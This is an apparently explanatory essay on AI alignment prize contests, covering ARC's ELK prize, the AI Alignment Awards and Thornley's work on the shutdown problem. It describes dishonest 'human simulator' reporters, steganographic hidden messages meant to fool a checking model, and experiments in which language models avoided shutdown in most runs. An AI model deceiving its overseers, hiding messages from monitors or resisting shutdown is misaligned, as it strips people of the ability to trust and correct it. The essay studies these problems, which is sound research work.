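Under the $5,000 rule, a proposal had to not be defeated by any of the counterexamples listed at the time. It could win even if ARC found a new counterexample soon afterward, and ARC said explicitly that entrants did not have to solve the problem. Karnofsky saw this as one of the contest's attractions, because an entrant only had to offer one plausible proposal, even if it failed as earlier ones had.

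ARC had no test for whether a proposal solved ELK, but it could usually tell whether it needed a new objection to refute one, which is much easier to judge. The 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 that it eventually awarded are therefore weak evidence of how close anyone came to a solution. Even if nobody had managed to refute a proposal, that would have shown only that ARC had run out of objections, and the next step would have been to test the proposal in practice.

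The 2021 document allowed that the game could end with a test case that defeats every strategy and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Such a case would have counted against ARC's hopes, and a contestant could have won an intermediate prize for contributing to it, but the main prizes were for strategies. Someone who thought ELK would be easy in practice, because real models would end up with concepts close to ours, had no obvious way to win a main prize with that argument.

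ARC had another aim that did not depend on anyone finding a good strategy. When it published the problem in *ARC's first technical report*, it wrote that it wanted people to understand how it evaluates progress well enough to start evaluating it themselves. ARC wrote in the contest rules that a major purpose was to help people learn the problem well enough to contribute, and it recommended the worst-case game as a way to "get into ARC's headspace". Karnofsky said that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

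The rules suited newcomers very well. Entrants could copy worked examples, ask basic questions and quickly find out whether an idea was on the right track. But people who have just learned to think as ARC does are less likely to notice what is wrong with that way of thinking.

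## What the 197 proposals showed, and how they were judged

According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won one of the 32 larger prizes, which averaged about $7,800. ARC did not award the $50,000 top prize, which it had offered for an especially promising new idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the first 30 proposals, from 25 people, as a separate batch and awarded $70,000 for them. It counted eight winners, though its list names only seven people, one of them twice. Sam Marks received the most, $20,000. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but could not accept it because he sat on ARC's board.

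ARC explained its decisions by grouping about 90 percent of the entries into families and describing a counterexample to each. It did this for the prize-winning families too, since a proposal could win without working in the worst case.

### Where the line for payment fell

Many entrants noticed that the human simulator must give the same answers about any two worlds with the same footage, while the direct translator can tell them apart. Some therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more as the predictor's internal state varies.

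ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds that a person who saw the footage might believe in, then describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal but reveal nothing. ARC had already listed this trick, so the best entries of this kind received an honorable mention.

A better version rewards answers for being useful. Developers train a second AI to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network as it works, from the reporter's answers alone. The reporter scores better when the second AI guesses well. The direct translator should do well, because its answers are a short, simple summary of what happens in the vault. The second AI could in principle work back from random answers to the dice roll, but this might take more computation than it has.

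Making the reporter useful to a person instead would not help. The human simulator answers as if the world works the way the person expects, so someone who uses its answers will predict the next hour of footage very well.

However, a reporter can also help the second AI by passing it hidden messages, which is known as steganography. For example, if there are sixteen equally natural ways to say that the diamond is safe, the reporter's choice among them can carry four bits of information about the activations.

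Another way is to give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that nobody watching can tell whether a back door is locked, and that it is locked 99 percent of the time. An honest answer gives the second AI only about 0.08 bits of information on average. But training might lead to a convention in which "yes" means that a certain number in the predictor is positive. If that number is positive half the time, the answer carries one bit, about twelve times as much. The labelled data cannot correct this, because people only label questions whose answers they know.

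ARC thought that such channels are essentially always available. It therefore gave only an honorable mention to proposals that they could defeat.

Other entrants found ways to block these messages. Some removed the reporter's freedom to vary its wording by reducing each answer to its meaning or by asking only questions with few possible answers. Some also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter could not make up each one separately. To send a hidden message, the reporter would then have to invent a coherent story about the vault that fits the footage, and choose among such stories in a way the second AI can decode. This could take an enormous amount of computation.

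To defeat these proposals, ARC had to imagine worlds in which it does not. Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have no connection with anything else the reporter talks about, so it can give any answer to questions about them. Designers could easily leave out questions about the moon. But wherever someone might have tampered with the cameras, the footage no longer establishes very much, and the reporter can vary many natural-looking details, including whether any tampering is happening at all.

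ARC acknowledged that this kind of encoding might not be feasible in general. It considered the assumption that the encoding is sometimes feasible a substantive addition to its pessimism about the world, and it awarded full prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

Whether a proposal won $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on how much worse ARC had to suppose the world to be in order to defeat it. This is a reasonable criterion, but other judges could have drawn the line elsewhere, and ARC found some cases hard. It defeated one group of proposals with a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one, and said it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether they deserved a prize. The question was less pressing because most of these proposals had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample.

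### Five other ways to win

ARC named the winners in six families. In the counts below, each named person or team is one entry within a family, and two entries by Karnofsky are included.

| Strategy | Entries named | ARC's main counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides messages in a coherent false story |
| Penalize reading too many of the predictor's variables | 6 | Sometimes fewer variables are enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
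| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 | The predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of modelling the world |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The most efficient compression keeps only what a person would believe |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 | Small changes in the predictor's state can mean large changes in the world |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes to the predictor | 1 | The reporter reads a tiny change in one fixed spot as an instruction to pretend |

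Marks won his $20,000 for the continuity proposal. Suppose a robber steals the diamond after putting a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it go up. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot between two situations in which the predictor's state is nearly the same.

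The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly, and its penalty may be larger than the simulator's. Developers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother description, but ARC doubted that one always exists. It had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favors the honest reporter.

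The sequence proposal came from Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas. Developers train a series of gradually stronger predictors, M1 to MN, each with its own reporter, R1 to RN, instead of attaching a reporter to one very powerful predictor. They penalize the complexity of the change from each reporter to the next, rather than the complexity of the final reporter. Honest translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions about a weak predictor, and if each step is small, adjusting an honest reporter should always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small.

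ARC's reply was that a predictor can change smoothly and still acquire a completely new way of modelling the world. Suppose it first makes its forecasts by method A and then starts to mix in method B, so that the forecast is

(1 − w)A + wB

where w starts at zero and grows. The forecasts change gradually. But the honest reporter needs a whole new translator for B as soon as w is above zero, and that translator is just as complicated when w is 0.001 as when it is 0.9. If a human simulator is simpler than this translator, the penalty favors adding the simulator. The final reporter might then answer honestly about whatever the predictor stores in the old way and tell people what they would believe about the rest.

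### How much to infer from the failures

ARC reported that several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to it, and that the number and quality of the entries surprised it. But it wrote that most entries followed approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible strategies. The proposals' convergence could mean that the space is smaller than ARC thought, or that the entrants all learned the problem from the same document and started from the same worked examples.

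At least one case favors the second explanation. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the first winners, a recipient of a retrospective prize wrote that he would have been only about half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He therefore suggested giving Viteri a quarter of his own prize money, and believed ARC had done so. Viteri went on to win $10,000 in the first batch.

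The difference matters for anyone who wants to argue that ELK must be hard because 197 proposals failed to solve it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ELK has an easy solution and that each entry has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the entries are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.99^197 ≈ 0.14

If an easy solution exists and each entry has a 1 percent chance of finding it, the chance that 25 independent entries all fail is 0.99^25, or about 78 percent. Someone who began with even odds that an easy solution exists should lower that to about 44 percent after 25 independent failures, and to about 12 percent after 197.

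Nobody knows the effective number of independent attempts, but it is certainly below 197. Some people sent several proposals, and more than half of the winning entries that ARC named belong to a single family. The 1 percent chance of an entry finding the solution is also a guess. If the chance is 0.1 percent, even 197 independent entries would all miss the solution about 82 percent of the time.

In the comments on the results, Xu wrote that it felt as if ARC had "mostly ruled out" a simple trick. He based this on ARC's roughly nine months of work on the problem, which seems a better basis than the contest alone.

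ARC inferred more from failure after a smaller prize in 2023 for two mathematical problems about filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. No one submitted a complete solution, and ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500, one shared by two people. ARC's main conclusion in *Matrix completion prize results* was that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. The inference is a little safer there because ARC could have checked a correct proof, but it still depends on how many capable people tried.

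### Why the entries could not test the worst case

All the counterexamples above involve imaginary predictors, so a proposal's failure in the contest shows little about how often a real model would end up with a dishonest reporter.

A verdict could rest on a case far from what the judges expected in practice. For example, some entrants proposed to catch the human simulator by checking whether another model could easily adapt the reporter to predict human behavior, since a simulator has to contain a description of how people think. ARC's counterexample was a simulator so scrambled that no model could adapt it to anything. As an extreme example, ARC mentioned indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for hiding how a program works.

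A commenter objected that this would take absurd amounts of computation. A 2017 attempt needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to hide a program that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. Another method would have needed about 10^27 years to hide a program that multiplies two-bit numbers.

ARC replied that if the method works at all, it multiplies the computation required by a constant, while the gap in computation between the simulator and the translator can be as large as the breaker likes. The commenter accepted this as enough for a contest about conceivable failures, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice. ARC partly agreed. It too believed that ordinary training could learn to use a scrambled reporter's activations, though the proposals needed more than that.

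Commenters on the Alignment Research Center's rules had run into the same limit. One proposed training the predictor to think in concepts that people share, which would make translation easy. Another replied that this might work in practice if it reduced performance only slightly and developers agreed not to build anything scarier, but that ARC was not looking for a solution like that. A strategy had to let careful developers keep up with those who took no such care. Readers asked more than once whether ARC knew of a strategy that solved ELK but was too expensive, because an example would have shown them what success looked like.

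After the results came out, a reader asked for ARC's overall view of ELK. Xu said ARC did not know how to solve the problem but was making rapid progress. He still thought a full worst-case solution was plausible, with "maybe 1/3rd chance". He expected that ARC would probably not relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why no solution could exist, or had gone a long time without tangible progress. Christiano had put the chance at perhaps one half before the contest, but these are two people's estimates, so the difference doesn't show whether the entries made ARC more pessimistic.

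A commenter told Xu that this was a mistake and that it "locks out the most promising directions". In general, many different models fit the same training data equally well. A designer can choose among them only by assuming something about their structure, and no useful assumption of that kind holds for every possible model. Nobody from ARC replied to this in the thread.

The objection is strong but not decisive. ARC hoped to find a property that distinguishes the direct translator from the alternatives however the predictor works, and nobody has shown that no such property exists. The contest could not settle the disagreement, because one would expect 197 failed entries whether ELK is hard or what ARC asked for is impossible.

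### How well ARC judged

ARC wrote that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" in judging the proposals, that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It apologised for the mistakes but said it did not have time to correct them. It also warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

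ARC paid an average of about $2,300 per proposal for the first 30 and about $1,200 for the other 167, assuming the $274,000 covers both groups. ARC's shifting standards may explain some of the difference. But later entrants also had more published counterexamples to handle, and the first group may have had a larger share of people who already knew the subject. ARC did not publish all the entries, so outsiders cannot compare the two groups. It encouraged entrants to post their own, and some did.

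The best view of the judging comes from a long argument with "P.", an anonymous entrant who had won $10,000 in the first batch. ARC gave only an honorable mention to P.'s fifth proposal, which P. believed had no known counterexample.

The proposal reverses the usual direction. Instead of training a reporter to go from the predictor's state to an answer, developers train a model to go from a question and an answer to a likely state of the predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the vault, they try each possible answer and see which makes the predictor's actual state most probable. In symbols, with Q for the question, A for the answer and z for the predictor's state, they choose the A that maximizes

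P(A|Q) × P(z|Q, A)

P. also penalized complexity, expecting this to select the honest model. An honest model can turn the word "diamond" directly into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest one has the extra work of figuring out all the situations in which a person would say "diamond", including those in which a screen is hiding an empty pedestal.

P. assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could answer at random, and argued that this did not apply. The reply was that ARC had instead classed it with reporters that are useful to another AI, where the counterexample is hidden messages. P. answered that this didn't apply either, because the model is rewarded for matching the true distribution of the predictor's states. It gets no reward for packing information into its output, and any private code would make the match worse.

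ARC's respondent then admitted to having misremembered the proposal, described an interpretation of it that would fail, and offered to comment on a more precise version. After P. wrote one, the respondent raised a problem with a model that generates the state one number at a time. P. pointed out that the original document had named a different kind of model, which generates everything at once. The respondent then realized that the confusion arose because he had been reading P.'s second submission instead of the fifth throughout the discussion.

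He now agreed that the idea seemed more promising than the ones that hidden messages could defeat, and sketched a new counterexample. The model might generate the camera footage before the rest of the world, detect from the footage that someone has tampered with the cameras, and stop treating the person's answer as correct. He compared this to an existing counterexample, but said his sketch was not yet a formal description and that he would think about it more. P. replied that the model would gain nothing in training by behaving this way, because the person is always right in the training set, but later marked this reply as no longer endorsed. The thread ends without a changed verdict.

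The honorable mention was quite possibly the right award. If the new counterexample works and is really an old one in a new setting, ARC's rules did not entitle the proposal to a full prize, and P.'s withdrawal suggests some doubt about the last argument. It is also unclear whether ARC misread the proposal when it first judged it or only when defending the decision. But ARC's stated reason did not hold up in the discussion, and it took a persistent entrant and several rounds of comments to show this. Most entrants could not have done the same. One posted a losing idea under the results to find out what was wrong with it and got no answer there.

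Some of the other exchanges were quicker and more useful. One entrant suggested training many reporters, testing them on unfamiliar inputs, and picking out the outliers, since honest reporters would be rare. ARC answered that honest reporters would not stand out, because there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs. The entrant agreed and worked out why a class of similar ideas would also fail.

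Simon Skade won $10,000 for a proposal in the largest family. He thought his proposal survived the counterexamples in ARC's write-up, unless he had missed something, but he was unsure how promising the method was in practice.

### What became of ELK

By November 2022 ARC had a new approach to the problem of the diamond and the cameras, one that did not depend on training an honest reporter. Christiano described it, as work with Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers first study cases in which nobody has tampered with the cameras, and look for the normal reason why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond. When the AI proposes a new plan, they check whether the same reason still explains the forecast. If the footage will show a diamond for some other reason, such as a photograph over the lens, they treat the plan as suspect. The owner only needs to learn that the forecast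 has an unusual cause, and doesn't need to understand the trick.

The difficulty then becomes defining precisely what a "reason" is inside a neural network. ARC published a paper on this, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and described the problem as central to its approach to ELK. People often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until they find a connection, and ARC wanted to formalize this habit mathematically. When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the work, the hope was that such a theory would make it possible to define an anomaly mathematically.

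Other researchers have tried simpler versions on existing models. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported very good detection on many tasks but not all. No method based on how a model computes its answers consistently beat simpler methods based only on activations. Detection also worked better on batches of cases than on single ones, which is a drawback for someone who must judge one plan for one vault.

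*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested the idea on datasets the researchers had deliberately altered. It concluded that the method may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones. The experiments did not use the formal explanations ARC is seeking, so they are only weak evidence about whether ARC's plan will work.

In a later overview of its research, ARC still lists ELK among its aims, but it counts only some of the approaches in the 2021 document as related to its current work on explanations. A reader of the overview criticized the agenda in an ordinary forum comment, with no prize on offer, and recommended a less ambitious and more collaborative version that does not treat ARC's direction as the foundation for a universal theory of how networks work. Someone replying from ARC's side called this probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on explanations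 began. Comparing the comment with the 2022 contest isn't fair, because the contest asked for strategies, but it does suggest that ARC could get serious criticism of its assumptions simply by publishing them.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced no solution to ELK. It now describes its work as theoretical research on formal explanations of neural network behavior. One of its researchers wrote on ARC's blog that in 2025 ARC's theory had advanced faster than at any time since 2022. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has published a series of posts on the obstacles still facing ARC's larger plan. ARC's next large contest, in 2026, asked for better estimates of what a network will output, and a computer can score those estimates.

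## Essay contests judged by panels, 2022–2023

After the ELK prize, two contests used panels to judge written arguments. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards took two open-ended problems from published papers and recruited judges from several organisations. Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, ran the other contest itself and asked entrants to challenge its staff's beliefs about AI.

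### Two problems in 500 words

Akash Wasil and a co-organiser opened the AI Alignment Awards in November 2022, with two problems for entrants to address. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, an agent that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run right, and then run past the coin when someone moves it. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown.

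In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers offered up to $100,000 but said most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They hoped to find promising researchers, make the problems of goal misgeneralization and safe shutdown better known, and make some progress on them. Newcomers were their "main target audience". Entrants had 500 words and could attach supporting material. Instead of proposing a solution, they could describe a new example of goal misgeneralization or a new obstacle to safe shutdown. The organisers admitted that such open-ended questions might confuse people, and they also offered prizes for defining the problems more concretely. Open Philanthropy gave the contest a $75,000 grant.

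A reader noticed that the official rules contradicted the website on the length of an entry, the judges and the deadline. The rules described a blind first round, in which about ten student judges would pass on every entry that scored at least 85 to about five senior researchers. Both rounds would use the same criteria:

- 25 percent for showing an understanding of a core problem
- 50 percent for explaining how the proposal addresses such a problem or otherwise advances alignment
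- 25 percent for explaining the proposal's significant limitations

The organisers replied that they had posted an old version by accident, so the judges may never have used these criteria. The criteria are still a good indication of what the organisers had in mind. An entrant who ignored limitations could earn at most 75 points and would have been eliminated in the first round. A proposal that would fail could still earn full marks if the explanation was good.

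The organisers confirmed that junior researchers would screen the entries if many arrived. Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett judged the first round. The senior judges were Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and was first author of the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem; Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when the contest opened; and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher.

### The dispute over the panel

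Jan Brauner, who posts as JanB, objected to the panel as first announced, with three senior judges and Langosco. He thought the contest was worth trying and that these four could judge it well. But after skimming their publication records, he counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference. It was the goal misgeneralization paper by Langosco, then a PhD student with ten citations. Brauner thought an outside researcher would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher "crazy enough to entertain their ideas".

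Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a partly measurable target, agreed. He expected large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He wrote that the judging would probably be fair and the entries might be good, but that the harm to the field's reputation would cancel much of the benefit. He acknowledged that the Inverse Scaling Prize raised some of the same concerns, but thought its more precise rubric, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced them.

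The organisers answered that they had chosen judges for their knowledge of the two problems, which few people had thought about seriously. They thought it was fine that the panel was reasonably, but not extremely, well credentialed. They had asked several machine-learning researchers for feedback before the launch, and none had called the contest extremely weird. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but did not think anyone had defined the two problems well enough for precise criteria. They invited suggestions for more judges.

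Brauner was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described if they looked up the judges. The organisers' best reply was that they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. This only partly answers the complaint about reputation, and it makes the contest less useful as a test, because the people the panel put off were also the most likely to disagree with it.

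Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction), was more worried about the judging. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution. He said this was by then a minority view in AI safety, and wondered what would happen to entries that proposed something less radical. He also found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays screened by students. He volunteered to join the panel but was not on the final one.

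Holtman disputed the question as well. He considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, and listed papers with mathematical results to support this. In one family of methods, designers adjust the agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to being switched off. According to Holtman, the 2015 paper contained a failed attempt to work out the details of such a method, and had "somehow launched the myth" that corrigibility is extremely hard. He thought the open problem was how to force careless people to use the existing methods even when it costs them money, and he wanted essays about that.

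A test of a research agenda should bring out objections like Holtman's, but the contest had no obvious place for them. The prompts called for progress on an unsolved problem, and Holtman blamed a paper whose first author was one of the judges. He may well be too optimistic, since a proof about a mathematical model of an agent doesn't show that engineers can train a neural network to fit the model.

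### What won

The organisers received 118 submissions and announced the results in July 2023. Seven entries won final prizes totalling $61,000, the largest of which was $16,000. The announcement reports five honorable mentions of $1,000 each but lists six people, one of them anonymous.

| Winner | Problem | Prize | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Theorems on why useful agents interfere with shutdown, and a way of training agents that do not |
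| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 | Training instils something correlated with the intended goal, as evolution gave people love for their children |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | Two desirable conditions on an agent's preferences contradict each other |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 | Train an agent together with an approximate proof that it will behave well |
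| Ethan Perez and three others | Shutdown | $6,000 | Use language models to write tests for language models |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | An agent will accept shutdown if it expects its overseers to improve its beliefs before restarting it |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 | People can predict one another's preferences because values form a hierarchy, and an AI could learn that structure |

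Some of the judges' comments were lukewarm. Wentworth wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but praised his unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. He found de Font-Reaulx's idea interesting and new to him, but noted that the paper did little to develop it technically. Ngo called Oitavén de Sousa's entry rough, but thought it contained ideas that might be promising after more work. These comments are reasonable grounds for a prize if the judges are looking for people who think well about alignment, but they are weak evidence that the contest made progress on goal misgeneralization.

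The entry by Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen was a full research paper, for which they had generated 154 sets of test questions. They found, for example, that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the prize money among the other three. This kept an adviser from profiting, and the organisers disclosed it. But the judges still had to assess a team that included a contest adviser, and blind grading can do little to hide who wrote a large research paper.

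The award also counts slightly against Holtman's worry, since the paper was ordinary experimental work, not a scientific revolution. The published results cover only the winners and the names of those who received honorable mentions, so it is unclear whether the judges turned down other modest proposals.

### Thornley's argument

Thornley, a philosopher, wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The 2015 paper had suggested that this is difficult for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning agents that give every outcome a number and choose the action with the highest average. Thornley's theorems suggested that it is difficult for a much wider class of agents.

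The philosopher David Thorstad gives a clear statement of the first theorem, though he doubts that it has the importance people attach to it. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
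3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
4. It does not care about shifts in probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
5. It decides what to do now by predicting what it would choose later.
6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. In this invented example, the chance of shutdown is 50 percent if it leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it interferes and 90 percent if it presses. By the sixth assumption, the agent sees these options as different mixtures of the same two results, shutting down and carrying on. By the third assumption, it chooses the mixture with the best chance of the result it prefers. It therefore interferes if it prefers carrying on, presses the button if it prefers shutting down, and leaves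 the button alone only if it has no preference.

Designers might therefore try to make the agent exactly indifferent between the two results, but a small change can break that indifference. Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between shutting down now and running for another hour. If someone puts one more coin within its reach during that hour, the agent now prefers to keep running and has a reason to protect itself from the shutdown button. A useful agent notices many such differences because its job requires it. Thornley concluded that more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations.

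Thornley proposed dropping another common assumption, completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone who cannot choose between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains will probably still be unable to choose if the hotel in Rome takes £20 off the bill. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and proposed training agents to have one between any two futures in which shutdown happens at different times. They would still prefer more coins to fewer when the shutdown time is the same.

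The gap alone does not determine what the agent should do when its actions have uncertain results, so Thornley added principles for comparing gambles. Roughly, the agent should reject an action that leaves it worse off for every possible time of shutdown. Suppose the agent is equally likely to shut down early with 3 coins or late with 10, and can pay one coin to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 percent. An agent that maximizes its average number of coins will pay, because the average rises from 6.5 to 8.3. Thornley's agent compares the two cases separately. Paying would leave it with 2 coins instead of 3 if it shuts down early and 9 instead of 10 if it shuts down late, so it keeps its coin and leaves the shutdown button alone.

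Thornley acknowledged that the training method was speculative, that the proposal was complicated, and that an agent might lose its preferential gaps as it became more capable. Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted a much more condensed version that looked more deeply at what happens when an agent breaks the standard axioms of rational choice.

Snyder's entry shows one price of any such solution. He considered two conditions. According to the first, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected value. According to the second, if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it. Both seem sensible, but consider these four actions, again with invented figures:

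| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 90% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the agent picks, it would rather have picked another. Soares expected the result to be a useful tool because one can ask which of the two conditions any proposal gives up. Thornley's agent reasons as the second condition requires, so it has to give up the first, at least in cases like this one.

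### The later course of the idea

Thornley's theorems passed peer review. *Philosophical Studies* accepted *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), a version with three theorems, less than nine months after the contest results. The published version also makes clear that the agents in question will often interfere with the button even when they have to give something up to do so. Soares had praised a result that strengthened his own paper's claim, so the judgment of the journal's reviewers is a useful second opinion.

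The proposed solution took longer to test. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, called it the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and designed a reward to train agents to follow it. The agent plays the same small game many times, and in each run it can change when the game ends. It earns less each time it repeats a game length. If it cannot remember the earlier runs, it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as possible in that time.

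Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) published the work in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, describing their results as initial evidence that the method could train advanced agents. By then, Thornley had renamed the idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible course of events. He last revised that paper in July 2026.

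The researchers measure two properties. Neutrality is

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the game has length l. If there are two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

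*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and to language models. According to Thorstad, the agents trained in small grid worlds came close to the best possible scores on both measures. A post on the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results for four language models in a new kind of situation, where the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward. In a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low, it was 17 to 27 points lower. The training clearly had an effect outside the setting in which the models learned, but reductions of this size are far from the reliability one would want from a shutdown mechanism.

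Other researchers have turned to incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same three-part description of the shutdown problem to an AI assistant that can block or cause its own shutdown. Corrigibility still attracts prize money, and *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes plans to give more than $100,000 in retrospective prizes.

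The first of Thorstad's two main criticisms concerns the sixth assumption, that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. If somebody does, the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind disobeying them. Thorstad compares this with his dog, who prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. To show that a dangerous AI would resist shutdown, one would also have to assume that it is badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it.

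This is a good objection to using the theorem to argue that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but it is less damaging to Thornley's solution. The main reason for wanting a reliable shutdown mechanism is that training may fail to make the agent care about people's wishes, and such an agent would have no reason to treat a request as the dog does.

Experiments have not yet settled how often real systems resist shutdown. In one that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly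 how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested, so confusing instructions may have caused much of it.

Thorstad's second criticism is that agents of this kind perform worse than they need to. For example, an agent might be able to collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent extends it every time. The neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet both get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each game only with others of the same length. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, and the gap can grow without limit. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

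Thorstad's criticism also applies to Snyder's second condition, which has the agent compare actions case by case without asking how each action changes the odds. Some of the lost performance is intended, however. An agent designed not to fight for extra time will give up what it could have done with that time, though its owners can still decide to run it for longer. How much the loss matters depends on how often useful work requires an agent to extend its own running time without asking, which a grid world can't show. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

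By 2026, an entry to an essay contest had led to a journal article, a training method, tests on language models and serious criticism. It is hard to say how much of this the contest caused, because Thornley wrote in his entry that he intended to keep working on the idea, and he might have started it without a prize.

### A funder invites challenges to its beliefs

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened the AI Worldviews Contest to find considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced a similar contest in 2022 but abandoned it when the exchange collapsed that November.

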